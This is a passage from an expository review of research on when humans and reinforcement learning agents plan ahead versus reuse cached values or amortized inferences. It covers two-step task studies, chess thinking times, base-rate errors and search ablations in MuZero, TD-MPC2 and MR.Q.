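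Eighteen people with brain damage and 30 healthy people played a board game where the aim is to get four pieces in a row. All but one of the people with brain damage had also played the two-step task. The board allows about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. Holton and colleagues fitted a model that searches the most promising moves first, scores the positions it reaches by simple features such as three pieces in a row, and discards moves that look much worse than the best one. The fitted model searched several moves ahead, which is consistent with players planning part of the way and then relying on a quick evaluation. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex searched less deeply than people with damage elsewhere (p = 0.013), but not significantly less deeply than healthy players (p = 0.073). They also overlooked useful features of the board more often than either of the other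 groups.

The two games differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show why planning appeared in only one. But it does show that a person's score on the two-step task can't be used to measure how much they plan elsewhere. These older players also tended to repeat a choice after a win. In the model, this counts as a cached value, but their choices would look much the same if they stored no value and followed the rule "stay with what just worked."

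## Do people plan more when planning is worth more?

If people plan only when they expect the gain to outweigh the effort, they should plan little in a game where planning earns almost nothing. The two-step task is such a game, although researchers had used it for years to measure how much people plan. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, simulated players who mixed planning and caching in different proportions, using 1,000 sets of drifting win chances and a wide range of learning rates and choice randomness. Players who planned more did not win noticeably more often at any setting. Two later variants of the task had nearly the same flaw.

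### Why planning earned so little

Kool and colleagues traced the problem to five features of the game. The win chances stay between 25% and 75%, so any two symbols differ by only about 17 percentage points on average. The chances drift so slowly that cached values can track them. A player who picks the better first symbol still lands on the wrong pair 30% of the time. Each pair offers two symbols, so both pairs usually contain a fairly good one. Each result is only a win or a loss, which gives little information about a symbol's value.

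The best symbols in the two pairs differ by about 13 percentage points on average. Choosing the right first symbol raises the chance of reaching the better pair from 30% to 70%, so it adds roughly 40% of 13, or about 5 points. A player who chose the first symbol at random would be right half the time and would lose less than 3 points compared with always choosing correctly, which is about five wins in 201 trials. A caching player does better than chance, so planning adds even less than that.

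Kool and colleagues then designed a version without these flaws. The payoffs are points that drift over a wide range, and each route always leads to the same place. A round begins in one of two starting states and involves only one choice, and both states offer routes to the same two places. A planner that finds a large prize from one starting state can immediately choose the route to it from the other, while a caching agent must learn the values for each starting state separately. The right choice is now worth about a third of the range of payoffs, more than six times as much as in the original.

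People relied more on planning in the new version. But planning is also easier when every route has one certain destination, so comparing the two games can't show whether people planned more because they gained more from it or because it took less effort.

### Raising the stakes

Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, changed the gain from planning by multiplying the rewards. In the new version of the game, people planned more when the stakes were high. In the original version, where planning brings no extra reward, the stakes made no difference.

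Higher stakes increased planning only in the game where planning earned more points. Suppose the effort of planning is equivalent to 2 points and planning gains 1 point. Multiplying the rewards by five raises the gain to 5 points, so planning becomes worthwhile. If planning gains nothing, multiplying the rewards leaves the gain at zero. If high stakes had simply made people more alert or more willing to work, they should have planned more in both games. People apparently responded to how much planning would add, not to the size of the reward itself.

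The misunderstandings that Feher da Silva and Hare found in the original game raise one doubt. Players who misunderstood the rules could plan harder when the stakes rise without their choices looking any more model-based. The experiments also don't show how people know what planning would add. They could estimate it each time, or they could have learned from earlier rounds that effort helps in one game and not in the other.

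### Varying the fee and the benefit separately

He and Lieder's reanalysis of how people learn to plan drew on a four-group experiment described in *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (He, Jain and Lieder, 2022). In the experiment, 208 people played 35 rounds of the Mouselab-MDP game, in which players click to reveal hidden rewards. The rewards were either large (−1000, −100, −50, 50 or 100) or small (−6, −4, −2, 2, 4 or 6), and each click deducted either 1 or 5 points.

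The value of a first click can be calculated for a player choosing between two paths that look alike. With the small rewards, an unseen location is worth 0 on average. A player who uncovers one location, takes it if it is positive and otherwise takes the other path earns an average of (2 + 4 + 6)/6 = 2 points, which is more than a fee of 1 but less than a fee of 5. With the large rewards, an unseen location is worth −200 on average. Uncovering one improves the expected result by 160, mostly by avoiding the loss of 1000, and this gain is far larger than either fee.

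| Rewards | Fee per click | Gain from a first click, before the fee | Average clicks per round | Trend over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 160 | 5.58 | up |
| Large | 1 | 160 | 5.69 | up |
| Small | 5 | 2 | 0.64 | down |
| Small | 1 | 2 | 2.59 | down |

The number of clicks matched the calculation closely. The fee made a clear difference when the rewards were small but no significant difference when they were large. The groups' amount of planning also changed in opposite directions as they played, so people learned the right amount rather than starting with it.

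He and colleagues excluded 15 people who never clicked, because they had not planned at all. This weakens the results slightly. With small rewards and a fee of 5, never clicking is probably the best policy, so the exclusion may have removed some of the people who adapted best.

He and colleagues suggest that an internal reward for useful thinking helps people learn. After each click, this reward equals how much better the player's new plan is than the old one, given what the player now knows. If a player was heading for an unseen location worth −200 on average and a click reveals a location worth 100 on another path, the reward is 300. A click that leaves the plan unchanged earns no reward. The player therefore gets feedback on each click without waiting for the final score.

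### When predictions become unreliable

Planning is worth less when the planner's predictions are poor, and the same is true of caching. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, found evidence that the brain gives more control to whichever system has been predicting more reliably. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* uses the same model and explains that it estimates reliability by tracking the planner's errors about where actions lead and the cache's errors about reward. An agent with this record of errors can judge its planner before it starts to search, unlike an agent in the 2005 model.

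A follow-up, *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, found that people planned more as a game became more complex. But when the game was complex and where actions would lead was also uncertain, they relied on cached values instead. Brain scans in the study linked the inferior prefrontal cortex, a region at the side of the frontal lobe, to the reliability of both systems. These scans show that activity in the region varies with an estimate from the model, but they don't show that the region decides which system takes over. A rule based only on reliability doesn't include stakes, so it can't explain the 2017 result by itself.

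Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, asked whether people also adjust their use of the successor representation, which stores the states an agent expects to visit. In their game, 100 people repeatedly chose one of two islands and then one of the two boats there, each with its own chance of holding treasure. Between these choices, one random boat came to the player and showed whether it had treasure. A cached value for an island can't change after such a visit, because the player did not choose an island. A planner and an agent with a successor representation can both use what the boat showed.

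A planner and an agent with a successor representation can value the islands differently when the chances change. Suppose both have learned to take boat 2 on each island. The agent with a successor representation assumes it will take boat 2 again and values each island by that boat, while the planner values each island by its better boat.

| Chances of treasure | Island A, boats 1 and 2 | Island B, boats 1 and 2 | Island the successor representation favours | Better island |
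|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 15%, 85% | 32.5%, 67.5% | A | A |
| After a change that keeps boat 2 better | 32.5%, 67.5% | 15%, 85% | B | B |
| After a change that makes boat 1 better | 67.5%, 32.5% | 85%, 15% | A | B |

The weight on the successor representation, relative to planning, was 0.60 after changes that left the same boats better and 0.34 after changes that reversed which boat was better. The estimated weight was lower after reversals for 93 of the 100 players, but these estimates are not independent because the method pulls each one towards the group average. Kahn and Daw also simulated an agent that ignored the type of change. The analysis found no significant shift in its choices, so the method did not produce the result by itself.

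The experiment is good evidence that people rely less on a stored prediction after it has misled them. It is weaker evidence for two separate systems, because a single calculation with adjustable precision fitted the choices similarly. The experiment also didn't measure the effort of planning. People may have planned more because the stored prediction got worse, without considering whether planning was worth the effort.

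### From following a rule to remembering the answer

Practice can shift the balance the other way, from working out an answer to recalling it. Yang and Jiang (2025), in *Cost-benefit tradeoff mediates the transition from rule-based to memory-based processing during practice*, taught 33 people two sequences of five tasks and then asked which task came at a given position, such as the fourth in sequence A. At first, people can recite the sequence from the beginning to that position, which takes longer for later positions. With practice, they can go straight from the cue "A4" to the answer. Over six blocks of questions, people got faster, and the extra time for later positions shrank.

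In the model that best fitted the response times, a person compares the two methods on each question. Reciting is accurate but takes more effort the later the position, while remembering takes little effort but works only once the memory is strong. This model fitted better than one in which people switch to remembering as soon as a memory reaches a fixed strength, regardless of how much effort reciting would take. People also slowed down briefly just after the model's estimated switch point.

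Response times could not show whether people choose between the two methods or always use both at once, because both accounts predict the same times. Yang and Jiang therefore looked in brain scans for a signal that followed the difference in value between the methods, and they found one in sensorimotor and dorsomedial prefrontal regions. The case that people choose between the methods depends on that signal. People in this experiment stored answers, not estimates of reward.

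### Thinking time in millions of chess games

These experiments used unfamiliar games and at most a couple of hundred people. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* examines 12.49 million games, with 519 million moves, played on the website Lichess in 2019. Each player's clock runs down while they think, and a player whose clock runs out loses. The researchers left out the first moves of each game, which players often memorise, and the last moves of very long games.

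To measure what thinking was worth in a position, they used the chess program Stockfish. A search to depth 1 scores the position that each move leads to and looks no further. It stands for a player's first impression. A search to depth 15 looks 15 single moves ahead and plays above grandmaster level, so the researchers treated its scores as correct. They converted all scores into chances of winning. If m₁ is the move that the shallow search prefers and m₁₅ is the best move according to the deep search, the benefit of thinking is

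ΔU = U₁₅(m₁₅) − U₁₅(m₁)

The deep search evaluates both moves. In one position from the study, the shallow search captures a pawn with the queen. The deep search finds that moving the queen away from the king allows a rook sacrifice and checkmate, and that offering to exchange queens prevents the mate. If the exchange kept a 50% chance of winning and the capture left only 10%, the benefit would be 0.4. When both searches choose the same move, the benefit is zero.

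Players took longer over moves with a larger benefit in all 11 of the site's time settings. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, the average move took about 0.67 seconds longer in one-minute games and about 6.7 seconds longer in ten-minute games, which is about 1% of the starting clock in both cases. Each further increase in benefit added less time than the one before.

A player can't know in advance what thinking will reveal, so the researchers also calculated an expected benefit. They took the five moves that the shallow search ranked highest and gave each a bell curve of possible true values, much as the 2011 model does for cached values. The curve was wider where the two searches disagreed more. This measure predicted thinking times better. Players thought longer when another move might have turned out better, even if the deep search confirmed their first choice. The measure still uses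 information players don't have, because the width of each curve depends on the result of the deep search.

In every time setting, thinking time tracked the benefit of planning more closely among stronger players, though the researchers call the increase modest. This result could be biased because Stockfish's initial evaluations may be more like those of strong players than weak ones. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a program trained to imitate lower-rated players, and the result held.

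### The price of time on a chess clock

In the 2011 model, the price of thinking rises in proportion to time, at the average rate of reward. That doesn't suit chess, where the aim is to win before the clock runs out. The researchers estimated the price from the games themselves, by counting how often players with a given advantage won with different amounts of time left. Each extra second took more off a player's chance of winning than the last, and the loss was greater when less time remained. A formula with this shape is

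cost = a(t/T)ᵇ

where t is the time spent on the move, T is the time left on the clock, and b is greater than 1. The longest time worth spending for a benefit ΔU is then T(ΔU/a)^(1/b). With a = 10, b = 2 and 300 seconds left, a benefit of 0.1 justifies 30 seconds and a benefit of 0.4 justifies 60. Four times the benefit justifies only twice the time, which is the kind of flattening that the players' times showed.

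Players departed from the best policy in two ways. They responded too little to the time left on the clock, and they thought for different lengths of time in different time settings even when the clock, the position and the benefit of thinking were the same. The researchers suggest that players may store a usual thinking time for each kind of game and reuse it, which would mean that deciding how long to think also relies partly on a stored value.

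Players weren't randomly assigned positions or time settings, so the games can't show that the benefit of thinking made players think longer. Positions where thought pays off are often harder in other ways, for example because many moves look plausible. A player who compares moves until one stands out will take longer in these positions without ever judging whether more thought is worthwhile. Hick's law alone could produce the flattening. The sample of millions makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out difficulty. Difficulty doesn't explain why players with longer time settings responded more to the benefit, but players choose their time settings, so those who choose longer ones may differ in other ways.

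The same caution applies to skill. Good timing may help players become strong, or a better understanding of chess may make critical positions easier to recognise. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same players randomly chosen positions and amounts of time on the clock, and following them as they improve.

### A repetition counter as a rival explanation

Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, argues that the brain can compare competing systems, as well as competing options, on a single scale of value. But some apparent arbitration could arise without any such comparison. In the model that Legler and colleagues fitted to their grid game, the chance of choosing a sequence of actions π is

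P(π | R) ∝ P(R | π) × P(π)

The first factor on the right reflects the reward the person expects from π. The second grows with the number of times the person has chosen π before, whether or not those choices were rewarded. Nothing in the formula represents effort.

For example, suppose a person has chosen X more often than Y in the past, but planning now favours Y. If the first factor grows exponentially with reward and the second is proportional to past choices, the chance of choosing Y is:

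| Past choices of X and Y | Y better by 1 point | Y better by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 3 | 48% | 71% |
| 30 and 3 | 21% | 42% |

The person makes the same calculation every time and never considers whether planning is worth the effort. Yet they seem to shift from planning to habit with practice (down the table) and back to planning when the stakes double (across the table).

This account does not easily explain the 2017 experiments, because it predicts that higher stakes should also have strengthened the planner's influence in the original two-step task. The planned values in that task differ so little, though, that the predicted change may have been too small to detect. The account also fits the clicking experiment poorly, because a tendency to repeat past amounts of planning would have kept the number of clicks steady, but the number rose in two groups and fell in the other two.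 Nor does a count of past moves explain why chess players think longer in some unfamiliar positions than in others.

The grid game shows that the explanations are hard to tell apart. Participants saw a default route that always earned about the same number of points, while the target moved up to 24 points away. The reward was 100 minus 2 for each point between a participant's score and the target, so the default lost about 10 when the target was 5 points away and 48 when it was 24 away. Of the 70 participants, 22 said they took the default when the target was close and searched for a better route otherwise. This strategy is a simple form of arbitration by expected loss. It also leads people to choose the default often, so a fitted repetition bias may partly reflect a deliberate decision to save effort.

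Changing the effort of planning while keeping the rewards fixed would distinguish the accounts more clearly, since the counter has no term for effort. The clicking experiment comes closest to doing this. With the same small rewards, players made 2.59 clicks a round when the fee was 1 point and 0.64 when it was 5. But the fee was shown on the screen, and people may be worse at noticing how much effort their own thinking takes.

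## Errors from reusing past inferences

It is hard to tell whether a choice came from a stored value when nobody knows exactly what the person believed or wanted. Probability judgments are easier to study because many have a right answer that experimenters can calculate. If people reuse earlier inferences when judging probabilities, their answers should err in predictable directions.

Researchers call this reuse amortized inference. Inference here means working out how likely each possible explanation is, given the evidence. Exact inference quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of possible causes grows. For example, a doctor considering 30 conditions, any number of which a patient may have at once, faces 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion.

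### From stored answers to a learned mapping

Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, pointed out that most inference algorithms have no memory, so they repeat all the work when a question returns. Storing each answer would help only if exactly the same question came back, so they proposed that people store the answers to small questions and combine them to answer larger ones.

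In these experiments, an enemy is trying to bribe a hierarchy of officers. A general has two subordinates, one of whom has two juniors. The general has a 50% chance of defecting, and any other officer has a 70% chance if their superior defects and a 30% chance if not. Suppose both juniors have defected. The chance that their superior has too is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. Now suppose the general's other subordinate has also defected. Someone who remembers the 84% can combine it with this news to get an 80% chance that the general has defected. Someone who had misjudged the first answer as 60% would get 73%, so the first mistake carries over in a weaker form.

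Gershman and Goodman used each person's answer about the superior in this calculation to predict their answer about the general. Among 146 people, the predictions correlated with the answers at 0.28 when the smaller question came first. When it came afterwards, the correlation was −0.11, indistinguishable from zero. In a second experiment with 134 people, answering the smaller question first also made people faster on the larger one, compared with a similar question that offered nothing to reuse. A correlation of 0.28 is weak, but even perfect reuse would pass on only part of an error, as the arithmetic above shows.

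A more general method is to learn a mapping from questions to answers. The system uses a function with adjustable settings, such as a small neural network, that takes in the details of a question and returns an answer in one pass. The system then checks how well that answer agrees with its model of the world and adjusts the settings slightly. After many questions, it can answer quickly even when the question is new. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) describes one of several earlier systems of this kind, which does computation in advance so that it can answer a wide range of later questions quickly.

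Like any stored result, the mapping should save at least as much computation later as it took to build. Unlike a stored answer, which applies to one question, the mapping uses the same settings for every question, so adjusting them to improve one answer changes the others, sometimes for the worse.

### An earlier question shifts a later answer

In *Remembrance of Inferences Past*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2018) tested whether people's answers to one question affect their answers to the next. In their task, a friend looks at a photo and mentions one thing in it, such as a lamp. The participant estimates, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely it is that the photo also shows something beginning with W. Some versions of the question list typical examples (a window, a wardrobe or a wine rack), some list odd ones (a wheelbarrow, a water fountain or a windmill), and some list none. Both lists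 end with "or any other object starting with a W", so participants estimate the same probability in all three versions. The second question, about objects beginning with W or F, never lists examples.

Dasgupta (2019), in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study, gives the average answers of the 78 people in the first experiment's analysis:

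| Examples in the first question | Answer to the first question | Answer to the second question |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 59 | 58 |
| None | 50 | 57 |
| Odd | 31 | 46 |

Dasgupta and colleagues' explanation is that people imagine a limited number of objects and judge the probability from those. Someone who starts from a wheelbarrow soon drifts to likelier objects that don't begin with W, so the estimate is too low. The second question gives no such starting point, yet people who had seen the odd examples still answered about 10 points lower. Because the wording of the first question was assigned at random, this is good evidence that the first answer influenced the second. The typical examples raised the second answer by less than 2 points, which could be chance in this comparison, although a regression that allowed for differences between people and questions found a reliable effect of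 about 4 points.

A second experiment suggests that people did more than repeat a low number after giving one. In it, 80 people answered some pairs of questions in which the second included the first ("C", then "C or R") and some in which it didn't ("C", then "T or R"). People's errors on the two questions correlated at 0.41 when the questions overlapped and 0.15 when they didn't.

The participants also had to remember three digits during either the first or the second question, to test what people keep from the first. If they keep all the objects they imagined, a distraction during the first question leaves fewer distorted samples to reuse, and the carry-over should shrink. If they keep only the final estimate, the distraction makes that estimate worse, and the carry-over should grow. In the overlapping pairs, the standardised effect was larger when participants remembered the digits during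 the first question (0.8) than during the second (0.56), and Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that people store a summary. That conclusion is shaky because the regression estimates for the odd examples were about −7 with the digits in the first question and −3 with the digits in the second, each with a standard error of about 2.2, so the difference could be chance.

In a third experiment, with 100 people, the friend mentioned a different object in the second question. After a question about a chair, the next might be about a book, which tends to appear among similar things, or a road, which doesn't. The typical examples carried over to similar objects (p < 0.01) but not detectably to dissimilar ones (p = 0.19). Again, the direct comparison was only marginal (p = 0.07), and the effects were small, at 0.17 and 0.11. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that people are selective about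 what they reuse.

### Neglecting and overusing base rates

A base rate is how common something is before any evidence about the particular case. Dasgupta describes two research traditions that found opposite errors in how people use base rates. Ward Edwards and his students showed people chips drawn from a bag that was mostly red or mostly blue, and people revised their beliefs about the bag too little. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a man called Jack, who likes carpentry and mathematical puzzles. They told some people that he came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told others the reverse. On average, the two groups of people put the chance that Jack was an engineer at 50% and 55%, respectively. By Bayes's rule, someone who says 50% when there are 30 engineers should say 84% when there are 70.

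Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2019) propose that both errors come from a learned mapping with limited capacity. The mapping has settings φ and gives an answer Q_φ(h|d) for how likely hypothesis h is given the details d of the question. The best settings minimise the average mismatch with the right answer P(h|d):

φ* = argmin over φ of E[ D( Q_φ(h|d) ‖ P(h|d) ) ]

D measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and E averages over the questions the system meets. Common questions therefore influence the settings most, even when the events they concern are rare. A parent whose child keeps asking about squirrels gets a lot of practice on squirrels without seeing many. With unlimited capacity, the best system would keep separate settings for each question, and the errors would disappear.

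An invented example shows how a small capacity can produce both errors. Urn A's balls are 80% red and urn B's are 20% red. Someone picks A with 10% probability and B otherwise, then draws a ball. In 1,000 repetitions, A yields 80 red balls on average and B yields 180, so the chance that a red ball came from A is 80/260, or 31%.

Suppose one system has practised mostly on questions where the two urns were equally likely, so only the colour mattered. It can store two answers, one for red and one for blue. Nine in ten of its red-ball questions had a right answer of 80%, and the rest were the question above. For red, it stores the average of the right answers, 75%, because that gives the smallest average squared error. Another system has practised mostly on pairs of urns with identical contents, so only the starting probability mattered. It stores one answer for each starting probability. For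 a starting probability of 10%, nine in ten of its questions had a right answer of 10%, and the rest were again the question above, so it stores 12%.

| Practice | Right answer to the usual question | Right answer to the rare question | Stored answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urns equally likely, contents different | 80% | 31% | 75% |
| Urn A at 10%, contents mostly identical | 10% | 31% | 12% |

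On the rare question, one system neglects the base rate and answers 44 points too high, while the other relies on it too heavily and answers 19 points too low. On their usual questions, which they practised more often, the first misses by 5 points and the second by 2. Both systems' answers to the rare question lean towards their typical answers.

To measure these errors in people, researchers fit two weights:

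log posterior odds = α_P × log prior odds + α_L × log likelihood ratio

Both weights are 1 for someone who follows Bayes's rule. A person underweights the base rate if α_P is below 1, and the evidence if α_L is below 1. Dasgupta describes a meta-analysis by Benjamin that found α_L below 1 in most experiments with equally likely urns. It was lower still when the sample was large or the urns were very different, which is when the evidence is strongest and the right answer most extreme. Dasgupta and colleagues simulated these experiments with a neural network that had only two units in its middle layer and was trained on the questions the participants had seen.

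They also report a new experiment in which changing the mix of questions produced either error. This matters because a theory that predicts neglect after one history and overuse after another can fit almost any result if the history is unknown. The theory explains the case of Jack only if people had met many situations in which a description was more informative than a base rate, and nobody measured whether they had. One advantage of the theory is that the system needs no feedback. It can learn from its own model of how causes produce evidence, so it could develop habits of judgment even about questions whose answers are never revealed.

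### Gaps on practised and unseen cases

Engineers measure the same errors in machines. A variational auto-encoder learns to describe data, such as images, as the product of hidden causes. Its encoder network estimates the causes of each image in a single pass, using the same settings for all images. The amortization gap is the accuracy lost by sharing settings instead of finding the best ones for each image, as *Hybrid predictive coding* explains.

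In the urn example, the system that stores 75% has an amortization gap of 5 points on its usual question. If it could store a separate answer for each combination of colour and starting probability, it would close the gap on every question it has practised, but it would still have no answer for a starting probability of 1%. Using the answer from the nearest practised case would give 31%, when the right answer is 4%.

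Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, studied this further gap on unseen cases. They trained an auto-encoder on images of handwritten digits for 1,000 passes through the data. Its score on the training images kept improving while its score on new images got worse. They then froze the half of the program that models the images and refitted only the encoder to the new images. After this refitting, the score on new images hardly worsened over training, so most of the damage came from the encoder. Refitting to the test images helps locate the problem but can't fix it in a working system, which doesn't have those images in advance. A more flexible form of answer doesn't fix it either, because it improves the fit only on the training images.

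One remedy is to train the encoder on both real images and images that the program's own model generates, which gives it practice on unfamiliar cases. This works only as well as the model does. Zhang and colleagues included real images because even well-trained models produced images that weren't realistic enough.

Another option is to keep computing when a case is hard. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, describe an image-recognition network that cycles its signals repeatedly and stops once it is confident enough. It finishes quickly on many images and takes longer on hard ones. For the same average amount of computation, it was about as accurate as networks with a fixed number of steps, so one network could replace several. This stopping rule has the same weakness as the test in the 2011 model of Keramati and colleagues, which relies on the cache's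 own estimate of its accuracy. A network that is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image will stop early.

### From beliefs to cached values

Dasgupta compares amortized inference with model-free control, since both use memory to save computation at the moment of choice. In both, errors lean towards the typical case. In the hallway, suppose the sign is red on eight mornings in ten, blue on one and green on one. An agent that keeps a single value for the key will store 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.8. This is 1.2 points too low on a red morning and 6.8 too high on a green one, so on green mornings the agent walks to the hook and loses a point. A network that uses shared settings to estimate values for many states will make the same kind of error, and so will one trained to copy a planner's choices.

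The comparison fails when the world changes. A question about the urns includes the facts needed to answer it, so a new starting probability enters the mapping as an input, whereas a cached value reflects the facts at the time it was learned. If someone empties the red room, the stored 8.8 is wrong by 8.8 points on red mornings, which the agent has practised most. Dense practice protects an agent from averaging errors but not from this one, and in the 2011 model it makes the agent slower to check.

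Errors in cached values can also prevent their own correction. An agent that has stopped fetching the key learns nothing more about the rooms, whereas someone who misjudges the urns will keep meeting questions about urns. Practising on invented cases can help correct cached values too, as in Dyna's imagined steps, but it requires a model of the environment.

A cached value also directly favours one action over another, whereas believing that a photo probably contains a window doesn't make anyone want a window. The experiments on judgment are therefore evidence that people save computation by reusing conclusions, but they don't show whether people also store values for actions that are only means to an end. An agent could amortize only its predictions, learning a quick mapping from each morning's sign to where the key will lead, and still evaluate the destination by what it wants that day.

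## How much trained reinforcement learning agents plan

Researchers have tested how much agents that learn by trial and error also rely on searching ahead by switching off the planner and measuring how performance changes. With people, they have to infer whether an answer came from memory or fresh thought. In some simulated control tasks, the agent performs as well or better without its planner, while a recent chess program loses about 1,600 rating points.

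### Removing search from MuZero

DeepMind's program MuZero learned to play Go, chess and Atari video games without knowing the rules in advance. One part of its network turns the agent's observations into an internal state. Another part predicts the reward and the next internal state after each possible action. A third part estimates the state's long-run value and outputs a policy, which gives each action a probability.

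Before each move, MuZero uses this model to simulate many lines of play through Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates an action more often if the policy favours it or if it has turned out well so far. When a simulation stops, MuZero adds the network's stored value, much as in the plan-until-habit strategy. It then picks an action with a probability based on how often the simulations tried it, and the policy learns to match these frequencies.

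The search therefore supplies what the policy learns to copy, chooses the actions that produce the agent's experience, and chooses actions in the final test. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed search from different combinations of these jobs. They trained each variant ten times on each of eight tasks: two Atari games, a small maze game, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three tasks controlling a simulated body.

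| Variant | Search sets the training targets | Search picks actions in training | Search picks actions in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | one step only | no | no | 46.7% |
| Learn | yes | no | no | 68.5% |
| Data | one step only | yes | no | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | yes | yes | no | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | yes | yes | yes | 100% |

On this scale an untrained network scores 0%. Search during training raised the median score from 46.7% to 90.3%, and search at test time added the last 9.7 points. Most of the benefit of planning therefore came from amortization, in which the agent searched during training and stored the results in its policy. Search at test time made a large difference only in 9×9 Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-jointed pendulum. The figures don't show what an agent with no model would achieve, because even the One-Step variant looks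 one step ahead when it computes its training targets.

Agents that looked only two steps ahead in training still learned reasonably good policies, even in Sokoban and Go. When Hamrick and colleagues let trained agents run 625 simulations per move at test time instead of the usual 10 to 50, the median score fell 4.7 points below the baseline, possibly because errors in the learned model add up over long simulations. But replacing the learned model with the real game simulator, which makes no such errors, raised the median score by only about 2 points.

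Hamrick and colleagues replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action whether or not the policy favours it. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try each of the five actions once and pick the one that leads to the highest value. Agents that did this played much worse than agents that simply followed the policy. The likely reason is that the stored value estimates are accurate for situations the policy usually reaches and unreliable elsewhere, so a search that departs from the policy picks actions whose values are overestimated.

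Hamrick and colleagues suggested that skipping search at test time may be prudent in many standard environments, though they also suspected that these environments require too little reasoning to show what planning can do. They tested one algorithm, mostly in deterministic, fully observable environments. Results from later work on harder control tasks are more mixed.

### An agent that depends on its planner

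The agent TD-MPC2 controls simulated bodies, such as a humanoid or a dog. Its actions are continuous, so it can't list them all. Instead, it draws many candidate sequences of three actions, some from its policy network, and scores each with the plan-until-habit formula, using k = 3. It then draws new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process a few times. It takes the first action of the final sequence and plans again at the next step.

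*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared TD-MPC2's planner with its policy network during training. When the task was to make a simple two-legged body run, the network alone did about as well as the planner. When the body was a humanoid or a dog, the planner did well but the network did poorly. Much of TD-MPC2's performance on the hard tasks therefore came from planning at the moment of action.

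The weak network also limits the planner. The stored value at the end of each sequence assumes that the agent follows the network's own behaviour after the third step, so it reflects the reward a poor runner would earn from there.

Wang and colleagues trained the network to imitate the planner. Planning afresh for every stored experience at every update would take too much computation, so their agent stores the planner's earlier answers and renews a few of them. The agent learns from 256 experiences at each update but replans only 20 at every tenth update, so it renews about 0.8% of the answers it uses. The replanning adds 10% to 20% to the training time. On 28 control tasks, the network performed nearly as well as the planner. They suggest using the network without planning where a robot has to react quickly.

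Performance did not improve when the imitating network only suggested candidate sequences to the planner, but it did when the agent also learned its stored values from this better network. On the seven hardest tasks, the full method needed about 90,000 steps of experience to reach a set standard, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2.

How much planning an agent seems to need to make a simulated dog run depends on how well its network has learned to reproduce the planner's results. Removing the planner from TD-MPC2 would suggest that the task requires planning. Removing it from the agent of Wang and colleagues, which controls the same body and uses the same planning method, would suggest that the task hardly requires it.

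### When search makes an agent worse

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did the opposite experiment and added a planner to an agent that had none. The agent, MR.Q, learns to predict the results of its actions, but only to form a useful internal description of its situation, and it acts directly from its policy network. They gave it the planner from TD-MPC2 and also built a corrected version, MRS.Q.

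| Group of tasks | MR.Q | MR.Q with search | MRS.Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench, without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The Gym scores are relative to an older algorithm, and the others are in thousands of points. Simply adding search more than halved the Gym score and lowered the Control Suite score by almost a quarter. It made no clear difference to the score for the humanoid without hands and raised the score for the humanoid with hands.

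Chang and colleagues trace the harm to the stored values rather than to an inaccurate model. MR.Q's predictions were about as accurate as those of TD-MPC2, which gained from the same planner on most of the Control Suite tasks. Both agents learn their values with temporal-difference updates that assume the policy network will choose the next action. Once a planner chooses the actions, the agent rarely takes the one the network would have chosen, so it gets little experience that could correct a mistaken value for that action. The updates then carry the mistake into the values of earlier actions. Measurements after training confirmed that adding search to MR.Q made its value estimates much too high in nearly every task. In the Gym and Control Suite comparison, search helped MR.Q only on the task with a four-legged "ant", which also had the least overestimation.

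A planner makes overestimates worse because it searches for the highest estimate. Suppose ten actions are all worth 5, and the estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 6.5 on average, which is 1.5 more than the action is worth.

MRS.Q keeps ten separate value functions and uses the lowest of their ten estimates. For example, a familiar action might be worth 5, with estimates that differ by about 0.1, so the lowest is about 4.85. An unfamiliar action might be worth 4, with estimates that differ by about 2. A single estimate of the unfamiliar action would exceed 5 almost a third of the time, but the lowest of ten averages about 0.9, so the planner chooses the familiar action. With only two value functions, MRS.Q scored 0.63 lower on Gym and 0.40 lower on the humanoid with hands. This is good evidence that overestimation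 caused much of the harm, though MRS.Q also makes a few smaller changes and takes much more computation than MR.Q.

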